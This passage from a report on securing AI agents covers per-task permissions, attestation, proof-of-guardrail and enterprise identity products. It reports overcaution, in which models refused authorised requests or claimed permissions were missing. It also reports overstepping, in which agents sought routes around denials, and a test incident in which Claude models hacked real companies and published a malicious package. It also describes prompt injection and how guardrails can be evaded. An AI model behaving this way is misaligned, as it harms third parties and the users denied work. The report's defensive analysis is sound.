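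Two of the researchers also inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and judged them faithful, but one of the slices they print appears to be wrong. In that task, a user who has moved house asks the agent to redirect their scheduled rent payment to a new landlord. The slice looks for a scheduled payment that already goes to the new landlord's account, but just after a move the payment would normally still go to the old landlord. The bank would probably find no match and ask the user, so the mistake is unlikely to lose anyone money, but it shows how easily a reviewer can miss an error in a few lines of code.

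PAuth costs little to run. Translating a task cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents, depending on the model and the type of task, although every service has to do its own translation. Privacy may be a bigger concern, because each service receives the full text of the task, including parts unrelated to that service.

### Can the model enforce the permissions?

Once someone has worked out the right permissions, the easiest way to apply them would be to state them in the agent's prompt and rely on the model to comply. In *SUDOBENCH*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do comply, using 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. The scenarios in each pair contain the same request and documents but differ in one fact supplied by the software around the model. The model should carry out the request in one scenario and refuse it in the other.

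In one pair, a memo asks the agent to send a client's contact list to a colleague. The software labels the memo as written by a verified employee in one half and by an unverified outsider in the other. Other pairs change which actions the session permits. A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

The researchers tested ten models in April and May 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Newer models may do better. These are the averages:

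| What the agent had | Unauthorised requests refused | Authorised requests completed | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about sources or permissions | 40% | 61.0% | 5.8% |
| Source labels and a list of permissions | 86% | 62.9% | 49.3% |
| The same information, plus a perfect check outside the model | 100% | 62.9% | 62.9% |

In the first row, the two halves of each pair looked identical to the model, so it could pass only by chance. Stating the permissions helped a great deal, but the models still carried out about one in seven unauthorised requests. The figures are averages, and individual models differed widely. Grok 4.20 refused only 32 per cent of unauthorised requests. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98 per cent, but completed only 33 to 61 per cent of the requests they should have carried out.

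Attackers can also imitate the labels. When the researchers put a false source label or a false permission inside a document, the models followed it in 25 of 300 runs. A payments service that checks a signed token doesn't have this weakness, because text in a document can't change the token. Telling the model what it may do reduces the number of bad requests, but software outside the model should enforce the permissions.

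The perfect check in the last row is a calculation, not a working product. In many of the scenarios, a real check would only need to look up a list of permissions. Where the answer depends on who wrote a document, it would also need to track which text led the model to make each call, which is much harder.

No outside check can make a model do something it has permission to do. In a sample of 500 failures on authorised requests, the model refused in 22 per cent because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, without mentioning any permission. In another 12 per cent, it claimed to lack a permission when nothing in the software's output indicated this. The test's five-turn limit caused some of the other failures. Excluding those runs, the completion rate with full information was 66.7 per cent.

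Training can make a model less likely to go beyond its task. After Tu and Tu trained a small model on 1,500 tasks, it used excessive authority in 0.79 per cent of test runs, down from 4.56 per cent. They recommend using such training alongside permission checks and isolated environments, not in place of them.

### Tasks whose needs emerge along the way

For an open-ended task, even a perfect translation of the request can't determine all the permissions in advance. The complaint agent could start with permission to read order 1187 and the customer's messages. If it finds that the item arrived broken, it could then ask the authorisation server for permission to refund £40.

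The second request is riskier than the first because the agent has now read a stranger's text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) raises the same problem for follow-up tasks. One option is to clear the agent's context and work out the permissions again, but the agent would lose what it learned from the complaint. It is safer to let the agent ask for more access and have someone who can check the facts, such as the employee, decide whether to grant it.

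The agent also has to ask at the right time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers wanted a check-in before an agent changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted one when instructions were ambiguous. Models can follow clearly stated rules of this kind. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models given a written policy and a task acted without a required approval in only 2 of 600 trials. Some models asked again after the user had already approved.

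Every unnecessary question or refusal encourages people to grant more permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) treats a missing permission as a safer error in principle than an excess one, since it gives an attacker nothing. But it expects companies that enforce permissions to lean towards granting too many, because missing ones disrupt work. Claude Code's users have often granted broad permissions too. By June 2026, 62 per cent had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Many had also written rules that let the agent run any Python program, which permits almost anything.

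Isolating the agent in a restricted environment avoids many of these questions, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such environments as hard to maintain because someone has to configure them for each new capability.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents look for another route when someone denies a request. This is helpful if the agent finds a way to work without a sensitive file, but not if the user objected to what the agent was trying to do. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site before auto mode stopped it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode returns to asking the user, which brings back approval fatigue.

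Permissions can also become wrong during a task. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that a call may be within the agent's permissions even though the evidence behind it is out of date. If a colleague sends a replacement while the complaint agent is working, the permission to refund £40 still matches the original decision, but the customer no longer needs the refund. Giving the permission a short expiry time reduces this risk, and the payments service could check for a replacement before it pays.

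For the complaint, the retailer could let the agent read order 1187 and issue one refund on it, up to the price of the item and only to the original card. Anything else would need the employee's approval. A hijacked agent could still refund a customer who didn't deserve it, but it couldn't touch another order. Investigating a fault across a company's whole network has no such boundary, so whoever sets the agent's permissions has to choose between frequent approval requests and broad access.

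## What can attestation show about an agent driven by a model?

Environment attestation depends on someone knowing what an approved agent consists of, just as per-task authorisation depends on someone knowing which permissions a task needs. An agent consists of more than its code. Payroll software with the right hash will calculate pay the way its developers programmed it to. But two copies of the retailer's support agent could have the same program hash and handle the same complaint differently, because they use different models or one has a misleading note in its memory.

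The main objection to attestation for agents is that a hash identifies the code, but an agent's conduct also depends on its model's weights, its prompt, its tools, its memory and whatever it reads. Otsuka and colleagues add that a check at a single moment is inherently incomplete, because a model can respond differently to identical input and someone can change the agent's configuration after the check.

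### Measuring the parts of an agent

A machine can hash any file or message, but the hash only helps a verifier who has an approved value to compare it with.

| Part of the agent | Can a verifier check it? | Who can measure it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and libraries | Yes, against the build team's hash | The machine that runs the agent | With each release |
| Model weights | Yes, if the measured system loads them | Whoever runs the model | When someone retrains or replaces the model |
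| System prompt and settings | Yes, for the fixed text | The software that assembles the prompt | With each edit, sometimes each session |
| Tools | Yes, for tool code in a measured environment | Whoever runs the tool | Whenever its operator updates it |
| Memory | Only whether someone has tampered with the stored copy | The software that stores it | During most tasks |
| What the agent reads | No, because new text has no approved value | The agent's software can record a hash for later | At every step |

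Measuring the program, the weights and the fixed part of the prompt is practical. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* checks a hash of the system prompt in its simulation. Omega, a system by Bodea and colleagues that runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, measures each agent's code, model, policy and adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model). In their tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, but the prototype ran without the privilege-level isolation and trusted boot that the full design relies on.

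A match on the weights shows that the machine loaded the approved model, but the model may still be bad. Forough and colleagues point out that a model poisoned during training will pass attestation and then run faithfully inside a TEE.

Tools are harder to attest because other companies run many of them. According to Forough and colleagues, as of May 2026 neither the Model Context Protocol nor Agent2Agent had a standard way for a tool or another agent to present attestation evidence. Even a tool that passes attestation can return text containing harmful instructions. If the main agent has verified a helper agent and the helper has verified a tool server, the user can't automatically trust the tool server, because nobody has defined when trust carries over through such a chain.

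Omega encrypts each entry in the agent's memory and numbers it with a trusted counter, so it can detect an altered entry or an old copy that someone has put back. But if a customer's message tricks the agent into saving a false note, these checks accept the note as a valid entry. Many agents also keep long-term memory in a vector store, a database that retrieves text by similarity of meaning. Forough and colleagues found that no deployed confidential-computing framework protected these stores.

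### When another company runs the model

The retailer may not be able to measure the model. Its attestation report covers the agent's software on its own server, while the model runs at the hosting company. The agent can confirm that it has connected to the host's genuine address and can log the model name returned with each reply, but neither step shows which weights produced the reply. The host could replace the model without changing any measurement on the retailer's server.

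Attested inference extends the evidence to the host. In the usual arrangement, which Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, the model server runs in a TEE that includes the GPU. Before sending a prompt, the client compares the TEE's report with published fingerprints of the server's source code. Public logs keep the reports and code changes, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day.

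Providers mostly sell confidential inference as a privacy feature, because it stops the host from reading prompts. For an organisation that relies on attestation, evidence of which model answered is more important, but attestation provides this evidence only if the measurement covers the model's weights as well as the server's code.

Providers' offerings vary widely. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, Apple, Google and Meta all run such systems in production, though users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the systems that monitor for abuse. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes Google's version as difficult to verify because its source code is closed and outsiders have no compiled program to inspect. Cohere added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September 2026, and *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*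 (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can check it. Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a white paper on confidential inference in 2025. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to Miller.

Smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice use TEEs to distinguish themselves. Phala advertises a hardware-backed receipt with each response. Such evidence isn't always available, however. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public tracker that tests providers' attestation services, found no attestation for one of Venice's models, and its request for another timed out. The tracker also warns that a pass doesn't establish end-to-end privacy. For example, NEAR AI's gateway used to find its model servers through an address that the operator could rewrite. Changes in March and April 2026 removed that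 address and made the gateway verify each server. According to the tracker, this reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

Miller also describes a campaign in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, which routes prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala. This doesn't show that a TEE failed, since a prompt can pass through several systems before reaching one.

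Two proposals from 2026 would make the evidence easier to use:

- Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, defines a common signed receipt that ties a model's identity to hashes of one input and one output. It is an individual draft, and the receipt is raw evidence, so someone still has to appraise it.
- The Weight Custody Manifest, from the company OPAQUE, lets customers run a confidential model on their own machines. As Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains, the model's developer sets conditions for releasing the weights, and only a serving program whose attestation meets them gets access. The retailer could then measure the model server itself. But Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

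### Proving that a guardrail ran

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues avoid much of the measurement problem by measuring a guardrail instead of the agent. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls against safety rules.

Proof-of-guardrail is a system for people who use an agent that somebody else runs, such as a bot on a messaging service. The developer may claim to use a guardrail, but users can't confirm it, and the developer may not want to reveal the agent's prompts to an auditor.

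1. The developer starts a wrapper program in a TEE. The wrapper contains an open-source guardrail and its settings, and the TEE measures it as it loads.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. The TEE doesn't measure the agent, but the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls all have to pass through the wrapper.
3. A user sends a message, and the agent produces a response. The wrapper hashes the message and the response together. This hash is called a commitment, because nobody can later change either text without producing a different hash.
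4. The TEE signs a document that contains the wrapper's measurement and the commitment.
5. The user checks the signature, works out the expected measurement from the public source code, and recomputes the commitment. If everything matches, the named guardrail handled that response.

The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as the TEE. Their two guardrails were Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which searches the web to check factual claims.

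The researchers then tampered with the system by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. The user's check detected every change. Any sound signature scheme should give this result, so the tests mainly confirm that they implemented theirs correctly.

The TEE made each step slower:

| Step | Mean time without a TEE | Mean time with proof-of-guardrail | Increase |
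|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds | 29.7% |
| Agent's response, safety test | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 seconds | 20.41 seconds | 27.8% |
| Agent's response, fact-checking test | 1.93 seconds | 2.41 seconds | 24.8% |

The paper reports an average increase of 34 per cent and attributes it to encryption and network proxies. Producing the signed document added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. These delays are tolerable in a chat with a person.

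The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, or about $138 instead of $7.50 over 30 days. Most of the difference comes from needing a larger machine, because the enclave has to hold the whole guardrail system in memory. A company whose agent already needs a large server would see a smaller increase.

The guardrails made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught 54 per cent of unsafe items and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of safe ones. Loki caught 81 per cent of non-factual items but wrongly flagged 39 per cent of factual ones. A user could therefore receive unsafe text with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it.

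Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. The guardrail has to be open source for users to verify it, so a malicious developer can study it and find text that it fails to block. In their example, a financial news agent presents a valid proof along with misleading advice. A flaw in the wrapper could also let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. They suggest allowing developers to load only prompts, not executable code.

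Hosted models also remain a problem. In the experiments, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 ran on outside services, so the proof could show that the wrapper sent text to the specified service, but not which weights were running there. In a demonstration on Telegram, the commitment did not include the user's message, so the user could confirm that the guardrail had handled the answer, but not which question the answer was for.

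### Repeating the measurement

Even a complete measurement describes the agent only as it was when the machine took the measurement. In the earlier refund example, an attacker who altered the agent a minute after its check could keep using the agent's identity for almost half an hour.

The obvious remedy is to attest more often. Sokolov cites Keylime, a system that repeatedly compares a machine's signed TPM values with approved ones. But Bodea and colleagues report that attesting Omega's platform, model and agent from scratch takes about 25 seconds, which is too long to repeat before every £40 refund. Omega therefore keeps those measurements and adds only new ones for the user's input and the result, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

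A stored measurement is evidence of what Omega loaded, so it remains accurate only if isolation prevents later changes. Omega assumes that a component keeps behaving as measured after it passes attestation. Repeated attestation can therefore catch a replaced model or an edited prompt file but, as explained earlier, not a hijacked agent.

### Tying the evidence to each action

Frequent checks still don't connect a particular refund to the state of the machine that issued it. Sokolov proposes connecting the two by combining remote attestation, as RFC 9334 describes it, with signed records of the agent's actions. Each record lists the action, who authorised it, the inputs and tool calls, and the outcome. As in the TPM test described earlier, the TPM's signature ties the outcome to the machine's measurements.

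Sokolov compares the agent's own record to a crew's logbook and the hardware evidence to a sealed flight recorder. A reviewer gets one verdict from each:

| Evidence | Verdict | Meaning for the £40 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Action record | Authorised | The agent had valid permission |
| Action record | Unauthorised | Permission was missing, invalid or revoked |
| Action record | Indeterminate | The record is too incomplete to tell |
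| Platform | Attested | Fresh evidence matches the approved software and model |
| Platform | Contested | The evidence is genuine but shows something different |
| Platform | Expired | The evidence is too old, or a key or approved value has lapsed |

The combination of "authorised" and "contested" is the most useful, because it reveals a problem that the agent's own log would not show. The employee approved the refund and the record looks correct, but the machine had loaded a different model. Every action in Sokolov's test was authorised by design, so the test covered only three of the nine possible combinations.

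These records don't let a reviewer reproduce what the model did. Models often choose among likely words at random, so running the same model on the same complaint may give a different answer. To repeat the original run, the reviewer would need the sampling settings, the exact state of the random-number generator, and the same numerical software and hardware behaviour, because chips that add numbers in parallel can round them differently. Sokolov's method shows that a particular outcome came with a particular platform state. That is enough to investigate a swapped model, but it doesn't prove that the approved model would always have issued that refund.

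A record also comes too late to stop the payment. If an attacker hijacks the agent through a customer's message and stays within the agent's permissions, the verdict will still be "authorised" and "attested".

### Attesting properties instead of hashes

A verifier that approves exact hashes has to update its list whenever a developer changes a prompt or a library. It could instead accept any agent with a required property, such as being unable to send customer messages to unlisted addresses. *Attestation is All You Need* traces this idea to earlier work by Haldar and colleagues on attesting higher-level properties of programs, and to PRIMA, which extended measurement to information flow. The paper's own system, AEGIS, applies the idea to an agent's observed actions.

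Proof-of-guardrail also works this way, since the developer can keep rewriting the agent and still prove that the guardrail handled its responses. Jin and colleagues cite a related method in which a TEE proves that a model has passed a safety audit. Users learn more from this proof than from a hash of the weights, but the audit covers only the situations the auditors tested.

A verifier can check the properties of the software around a model more firmly than the model's own behaviour. For example, a wrapper can block every unlisted address whatever the model outputs, but nobody has a comparable way to attest that the model will ignore the next misleading message it reads.

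### A test environment that didn't match its description

An agent's surroundings also include its network, which a hash of its software doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The models were supposed to find hidden information in a fictional company's network. They were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, knew about the misconfiguration.

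Anthropic found three such incidents among 141,006 test runs and later found a fourth. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

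*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, also shows how much a model's judgement can depend on context, even though a hash of its weights stays the same. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, they judged 79 per cent to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1 per cent of its actions. In replays, Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90 per cent of the time when a reminder about the limits of the task was the last thing it read, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

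Anthropic believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. We can only infer what a particular check would have caught. Opus 4.7's container had direct internet access, so trying to connect to an outside address before the run would probably have exposed the mistake. The same test might have missed the problem in the Mythos 5 case, because the model got online with credentials it found during the task. A tester would have had to find those credentials and try them too.

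Signed evidence about the network settings might also have helped, but only if the verifier had the right settings to compare it with. Anthropic blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, so the approved settings could have contained the same mistake.

Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. It now asks testing partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation, have the model try to escape under supervision, and monitor each run as it happens. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" in the instructions, which previously told the model that it had no access.

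## What enterprises use, and what it costs

Products for controlling enterprise agents deal mainly with identity and permissions. A company can buy a directory of its agents, a gateway that checks their tool calls and a log of what they did. Signed evidence about each agent's software is often an optional extra, or the company has to assemble it itself. The core of Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform, for example, is a set of controls on running agents, and hardware monitoring is optional (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*).

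### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra is Microsoft's service for managing logins and access. Microsoft previewed a version for AI agents, Entra Agent ID, in May 2025, expanded it that November, and now lists it as generally available. Each agent gets its own identity, separate from any employee's, and needs a human sponsor. Entra notifies the company when the sponsor leaves or changes jobs.

Microsoft's access packages bundle roles and resources into a single approval and expire after a set time. This is better than a permanent role, but an agent with a month-long package for the refund system can use it for every refund that month. Microsoft had earlier promised tokens closer to per-task authorisation, which agents would request when needed for one file or one Teams channel. Even these tokens would cover a resource rather than a task, so a hijacked agent with a token for a channel could post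 anything there.

Entra can apply Conditional Access, which many companies already use for employees' logins, before it gives an agent access. The policy evaluates the agent's identity, risk and context, according to *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* (Farooque, 2026). Microsoft's examples of warning signs include an agent opening unfamiliar resources or trying to sign in unusually often. Such signals might expose a thief using an agent's credentials. They are posture assessment rather than attestation, because they describe how an account behaves and do not measure the software behind it.

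The customer still has to find its agents, choose their sponsors and decide what each package contains. Agents from other platforms, such as AWS Bedrock or the automation tool n8n, can also join. They can use either a helper program that runs beside the agent or workload identity federation, in which Microsoft Entra accepts an identity that another platform issued. A federated identity is only as reliable as the other platform's checks.

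### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore is Amazon's platform for running agents. Its policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway intercepts each tool call, checks it against rules written in the Cedar policy language, and allows or refuses it. Because the rules are outside the agent's code, a hijacked model can't bypass them, and a security team can change them without changing the agent.

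AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises this check for every action that goes through the gateway, but the customer has to make sure agents have no other way to reach the tools.

AWS's *Policy authoring guide* explains that a rule can match on the caller, the action, the gateway and the values in the request. These permissions can be very detailed, but they are standing ones. The sample rule that lets John issue refunds below $500 applies to every task John gives the agent until somebody changes it. To authorise only a single £40 refund, the company would have to add a rule for that task and delete it afterwards, or have the payments service also check a task token.

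According to AWS, a permission rule can use only the caller's identity and the inputs to the tool. It therefore can't directly check the agent's environment, such as whether its server passed attestation. An identity service would have to run that check first and put the result in the caller's token.

### An agent on Google Cloud

Stevens (2026), in *From an Entra Sign-In to an Agent Session*, shows how much a customer may have to build around Google Cloud's Agent Runtime, a service that hosts agents. Stevens works for a consultancy, Sakura Sky, and describes an operations agent that replies to support tickets:

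1. An employee signs in through Entra, and the company's website receives a token.
2. The company's backend checks the token and works out the task from the part of the site the employee used.
3. The backend calls the agent with its own Google Cloud identity. It passes along a user ID and the starting state for the agent's policy check.
4. When the employee sends another message, the backend checks the token again and confirms that this employee owns the session.
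5. The policy check updates its state before each tool call.

The agent never sees the employee's token, so it relies entirely on the backend to identify the employee. Only Google's permission system, IAM, prevents another program from calling the agent in the same way. Stevens found that far more roles than expected allowed such calls. A program with one of those roles could name a false task, and the policy check would then apply the wrong limits.

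In this design, the customer's own code limits permissions by task. Google Cloud authenticates the account that calls the agent, but that doesn't show whether anyone has altered the backend running under the account.

### The two agent protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth for authorisation, so the scopes that each tool's owner defines largely determine how narrow a permission can be.

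Agent2Agent reached version 1.0 in March 2026. AGNTCY explains that the protocol requires an access check on every operation, even a request to list tasks, so callers can't discover tasks they aren't allowed to see. An agent can publish a card listing its skills and the scopes each one needs. If an agent pauses to ask for authorisation, the request can pass up the chain of agents to a person. That person's approval doesn't automatically cover later messages about the same task, and whoever builds the system has to set the approval's other terms.

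An agent's card can carry a signature that proves which web domain it came from. AGNTCY adds a signed badge that links the agent to its publisher. AGNTCY notes that even when the badge is valid, whether to trust the publisher is a separate decision. Neither the signature nor the badge contains evidence about the software that is running.

Both protocols have to handle agents that have had no previous contact. Under the older arrangement, someone has to register each agent with each partner's authorisation server, then exchange and manage a secret. A company with 20 agents and 15 partners could need 300 registrations. Client ID Metadata Documents, another draft standard, would let an agent use a web address as its identifier. The partner's server fetches the agent's details and public keys from that address, so nobody has to register the agent or share a secret. MCP's July 2026 revision recommends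 this method where no registration exists.

### How many companies use these products

The available evidence on adoption doesn't support a percentage, and release dates show only what companies can buy, not what they have switched on. Microsoft learned from its first preview that few organisations understood how many agents they had, but it gives no sample or figure. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says it has quickly become common for people to give agents their own credentials, but it draws on public comments and conversations with the industry, not a survey. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* listed 16 products in November 2026, but this counts only what is on sale.

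A survey of security managers would also probably make companies look better controlled than they are. Managers who don't know how many agents their company has can't say what share of those agents have their own identities. The agents they miss are likely to be the ones that employees installed themselves and connected using the employees' own passwords.

### Four deployments

The most useful control depends on how much of the agent's environment a company controls. The rankings below are inferences, not test results, based on how the products work and on the experiments and incidents described earlier.

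#### A coding agent on an employee's laptop

Many companies already check laptops with device compliance rules. Management software reports whether the disk is encrypted, the operating system is up to date and the security software is running. If a laptop fails a check, the company's login service refuses it access. On some laptops, the report can also include boot measurements signed by a TPM, which are a form of attestation. These checks can keep out an unpatched machine, or a thief who has an employee's password but not the laptop.

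Device compliance checks do much less to protect against a hijacked agent. A laptop can remain fully compliant while hidden text in a file leads the agent to upload a private key. The usual compliance rules cover the machine, but not the agent's prompt, its plug-ins or whether the employee has turned on automatic approval.

NIST warns that an agent with an employee's local account can impersonate the employee and use all of their access. It suggests running local agents in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container. Device compliance is a sensible condition for any access, but confining the agent and giving it its own short-lived credentials probably matters more.

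Some new products address this problem. Agent Security Index lists a BeyondTrust product that distinguishes an agent's actions from the employee's and checks the agent's actions before they run. In October 2026, Aembit began giving employees' personal agents their own identities, which a company can revoke without locking out the employee. The index's descriptions come from public sources, and its own tests of both products are unfinished.

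#### An agent in the company's own cloud

Here the company can use both controls fully, because it builds the agent, issues its identity and runs the gateway. If the retailer hosts its support agent this way, narrow permissions for each task are probably the more important control, because the agent reads strangers' messages all day and attestation can't detect whether one has hijacked it.

Those permissions still depend on a reliable identity. As Stevens's example shows, a task limit is no use if another program can call the agent and name a different task. The retailer should first stop other programs from doing this. Hardware attestation is more valuable if the agent handles especially sensitive data, or if the retailer doesn't want to rely on the cloud provider's administrators.

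#### An agent inside a purchased online service

A company that rents an agent usually can't inspect it or install a helper program beside it, so it depends on the vendor to support a shared identity system. The company still controls the access it grants the agent.

The Drift theft suggests that this access deserves the most attention. A customer can limit it by granting access to fewer records, setting short expiry times and removing connections as soon as it stops using them. Where its systems allow, it can also restrict the vendor's tokens to particular keys or, as Okta did, to particular network addresses. These limits work even if the vendor has told the customer nothing about its servers.

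#### An agent from another organisation

Suppose a delivery company's agent asks the retailer for the address on order 1187. The retailer can verify which company published the agent, but it doesn't control the agent's software or prompt. Even if the delivery company supplied a perfect attestation report, the retailer would need approved measurements to compare it with and would have to decide whether the prompt was acceptable.

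The retailer's own authorisation check therefore matters most. It can let the delivery company's agent read one address for one hour and refuse all its other requests, whatever software the agent is running. Attestation could add useful protection between long-standing partners that have agreed what to measure.

### Writing and maintaining policies

Policy checks take at most a few hundredths of a second, though running an agent in a TEE slowed responses by roughly a third in one experiment. Staff time is probably a larger burden than these delays.

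Someone has to write every rule, and small mistakes are easy to make. AWS describes its sample refund rule as limiting refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail. The mistake is harmless in a sample, but in production an employee could spend an afternoon finding out why one customer's refund won't go through.

AWS can also translate instructions in ordinary language into Cedar, but someone who knows the business still has to check the result. In the *RAISE* tests, leading models wrote fully correct Cedar policies only about a third of the time.

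Rules also go out of date. In the AWS sample, the rule names a tool and a gateway. If a developer renames the refund tool or splits it in two, the security team has to update the rule, or Cedar will refuse the new call because no rule permits it. Naming the gateway also complicates the first installation. AWS tells customers to create the gateway without the policy, look up its identifier and then add the policy. The company should not let agents use the gateway until the policy is in place.

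### When a refusal stops work

Per-task authorisation will sometimes block a legitimate request. AgentCap lowered the task completion rate on AgentDojo by 3.1 to 7.2 percentage points. If a retailer with 10,000 tasks a month saw the same fall, employees would have to finish another 310 to 720 tasks. At five minutes each, that is 26 to 60 hours of work a month.

A real company's figure could be much lower for simple refunds or much higher for open-ended complaints. The calculation also leaves out the time the customer spends waiting and the time an engineer spends changing the rule.

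Companies may send every doubtful request to an employee, but NIST warns against relying on this too heavily. It compares the result to an attack in which someone floods a phone with login requests until the owner approves one. NIST also points out a danger in elicitation, an MCP feature that lets an agent ask the user for more information partway through a task. An agent could use it to ask for a password, and MCP's rules include a warning against using it for sensitive information.

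NIST mentions a possible solution called "flight plans", in which the user approves the agent's planned actions in advance. This fits the evidence from Claude Code, whose users rejected plans far more often than individual permission requests.

### Keeping measurements current

Attestation has its own maintenance work, because any change to measured software produces a new hash. To update its support agent safely, the retailer would have to:

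1. build the new version and record its measurement;
2. add the measurement to the verifier's approved list before any server starts the new version;
3. accept both versions while the servers change over;
4. remove the old measurement and revoke credentials that the old version still holds.

If the team forgets the second step, the updated agents can't get an identity, and customers stop receiving refunds. If it forgets the last step, an attacker can still use the old version. An urgent security patch leaves less time to get the order right. The team may also have to do the same work when the cloud provider updates firmware that the measurement covers.

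The number of approved values depends on how the company measures the agent. Suppose it has three operating-system images, four versions of the agent and five prompts in use. If one hash covers everything, the number of possible approved values is:

3 × 4 × 5 = 60

If it measures each part separately, it needs only:

3 + 4 + 5 = 12

Separate measurements are easier to maintain, but they allow combinations that nobody has tested. The company can add rules about which versions may run together, but this brings back some of the maintenance work.

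### Old systems and dependence on one cloud

Many older systems accept only a static API key, which people often leave unprotected in configuration files and logs, according to NIST.

If a company keeps the key behind a gateway, the gateway can check the agent's task token and then use the key to call the old system. A company can make an old payments system much safer this way without replacing it. The payments system still receives the same key every time, so its logs don't show which agent made a request, and it can't refuse a request that the gateway wrongly let through. The company has to protect the gateway carefully, keep its own record of each request, and replace the key from time to time, often by hand.

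Dependence on one cloud is harder to see at first. Cedar is open source, but Cedar rules for AgentCore aren't easy to move because AWS doesn't let them define new types of user or resource, or refer to types from outside AgentCore. A company that changed provider could keep the logic of its rules but would have to rewrite the names and retest everything. Hardware evidence causes a similar problem because processor makers use different report formats.

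Using several clouds also adds integration work. In Stevens's design, Microsoft Entra identifies the employee and Google hosts the agent, so the customer has to write the code that connects them. One default setting makes Entra issue tokens in an older format, which names the issuer and the application differently from the newer one. Stevens recommends choosing the newer format and rejecting everything else, so that the backend needs only one set of rules.

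### Official guidance

NIST began with a February 2026 concept paper, in which Booth and colleagues proposed a project at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The example might cover agents that help with office work, security or software development. The paper leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources for now, so the project wouldn't initially help with the hardest of the four deployments.

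Only one of the six standards or frameworks the paper describes, SPIFFE with its SPIRE software, checks what is running. The paper raises but doesn't answer the questions of whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware or software and how to enforce this.

Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper received more than 600 formal responses. Several companies also published their views, including SpruceID and 1Password, which both sell products in this field. SpruceID compared prompt injection to attempts to fool face-recognition systems, whose designers expect attacks and use several layers of defence. It wants monitoring and firm limits on what a hijacked agent can do. 1Password called for authentication and authorisation that adapt as an agent's behaviour changes.

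NIST's August article draws on these responses. It urges companies to give every agent its own identity and to stop relying on static keys, broad permissions and constant human approval. It recommends many of the authorisation standards described earlier, including detailed OAuth requests and sender-constrained tokens, and mentions transaction tokens as work in progress. It covers environment checks in much less detail. It notes that where an agent runs greatly affects how a company can identify it, and that many people expect cloud services to make better use of hardware security.

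Enterprise Security Tech reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners similarly recommend a distinct identity for every agent, tightly limited privileges and continuous verification.

More detailed documents are arriving slowly. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from theft and misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second article in NIST's series on agents, followed in October.

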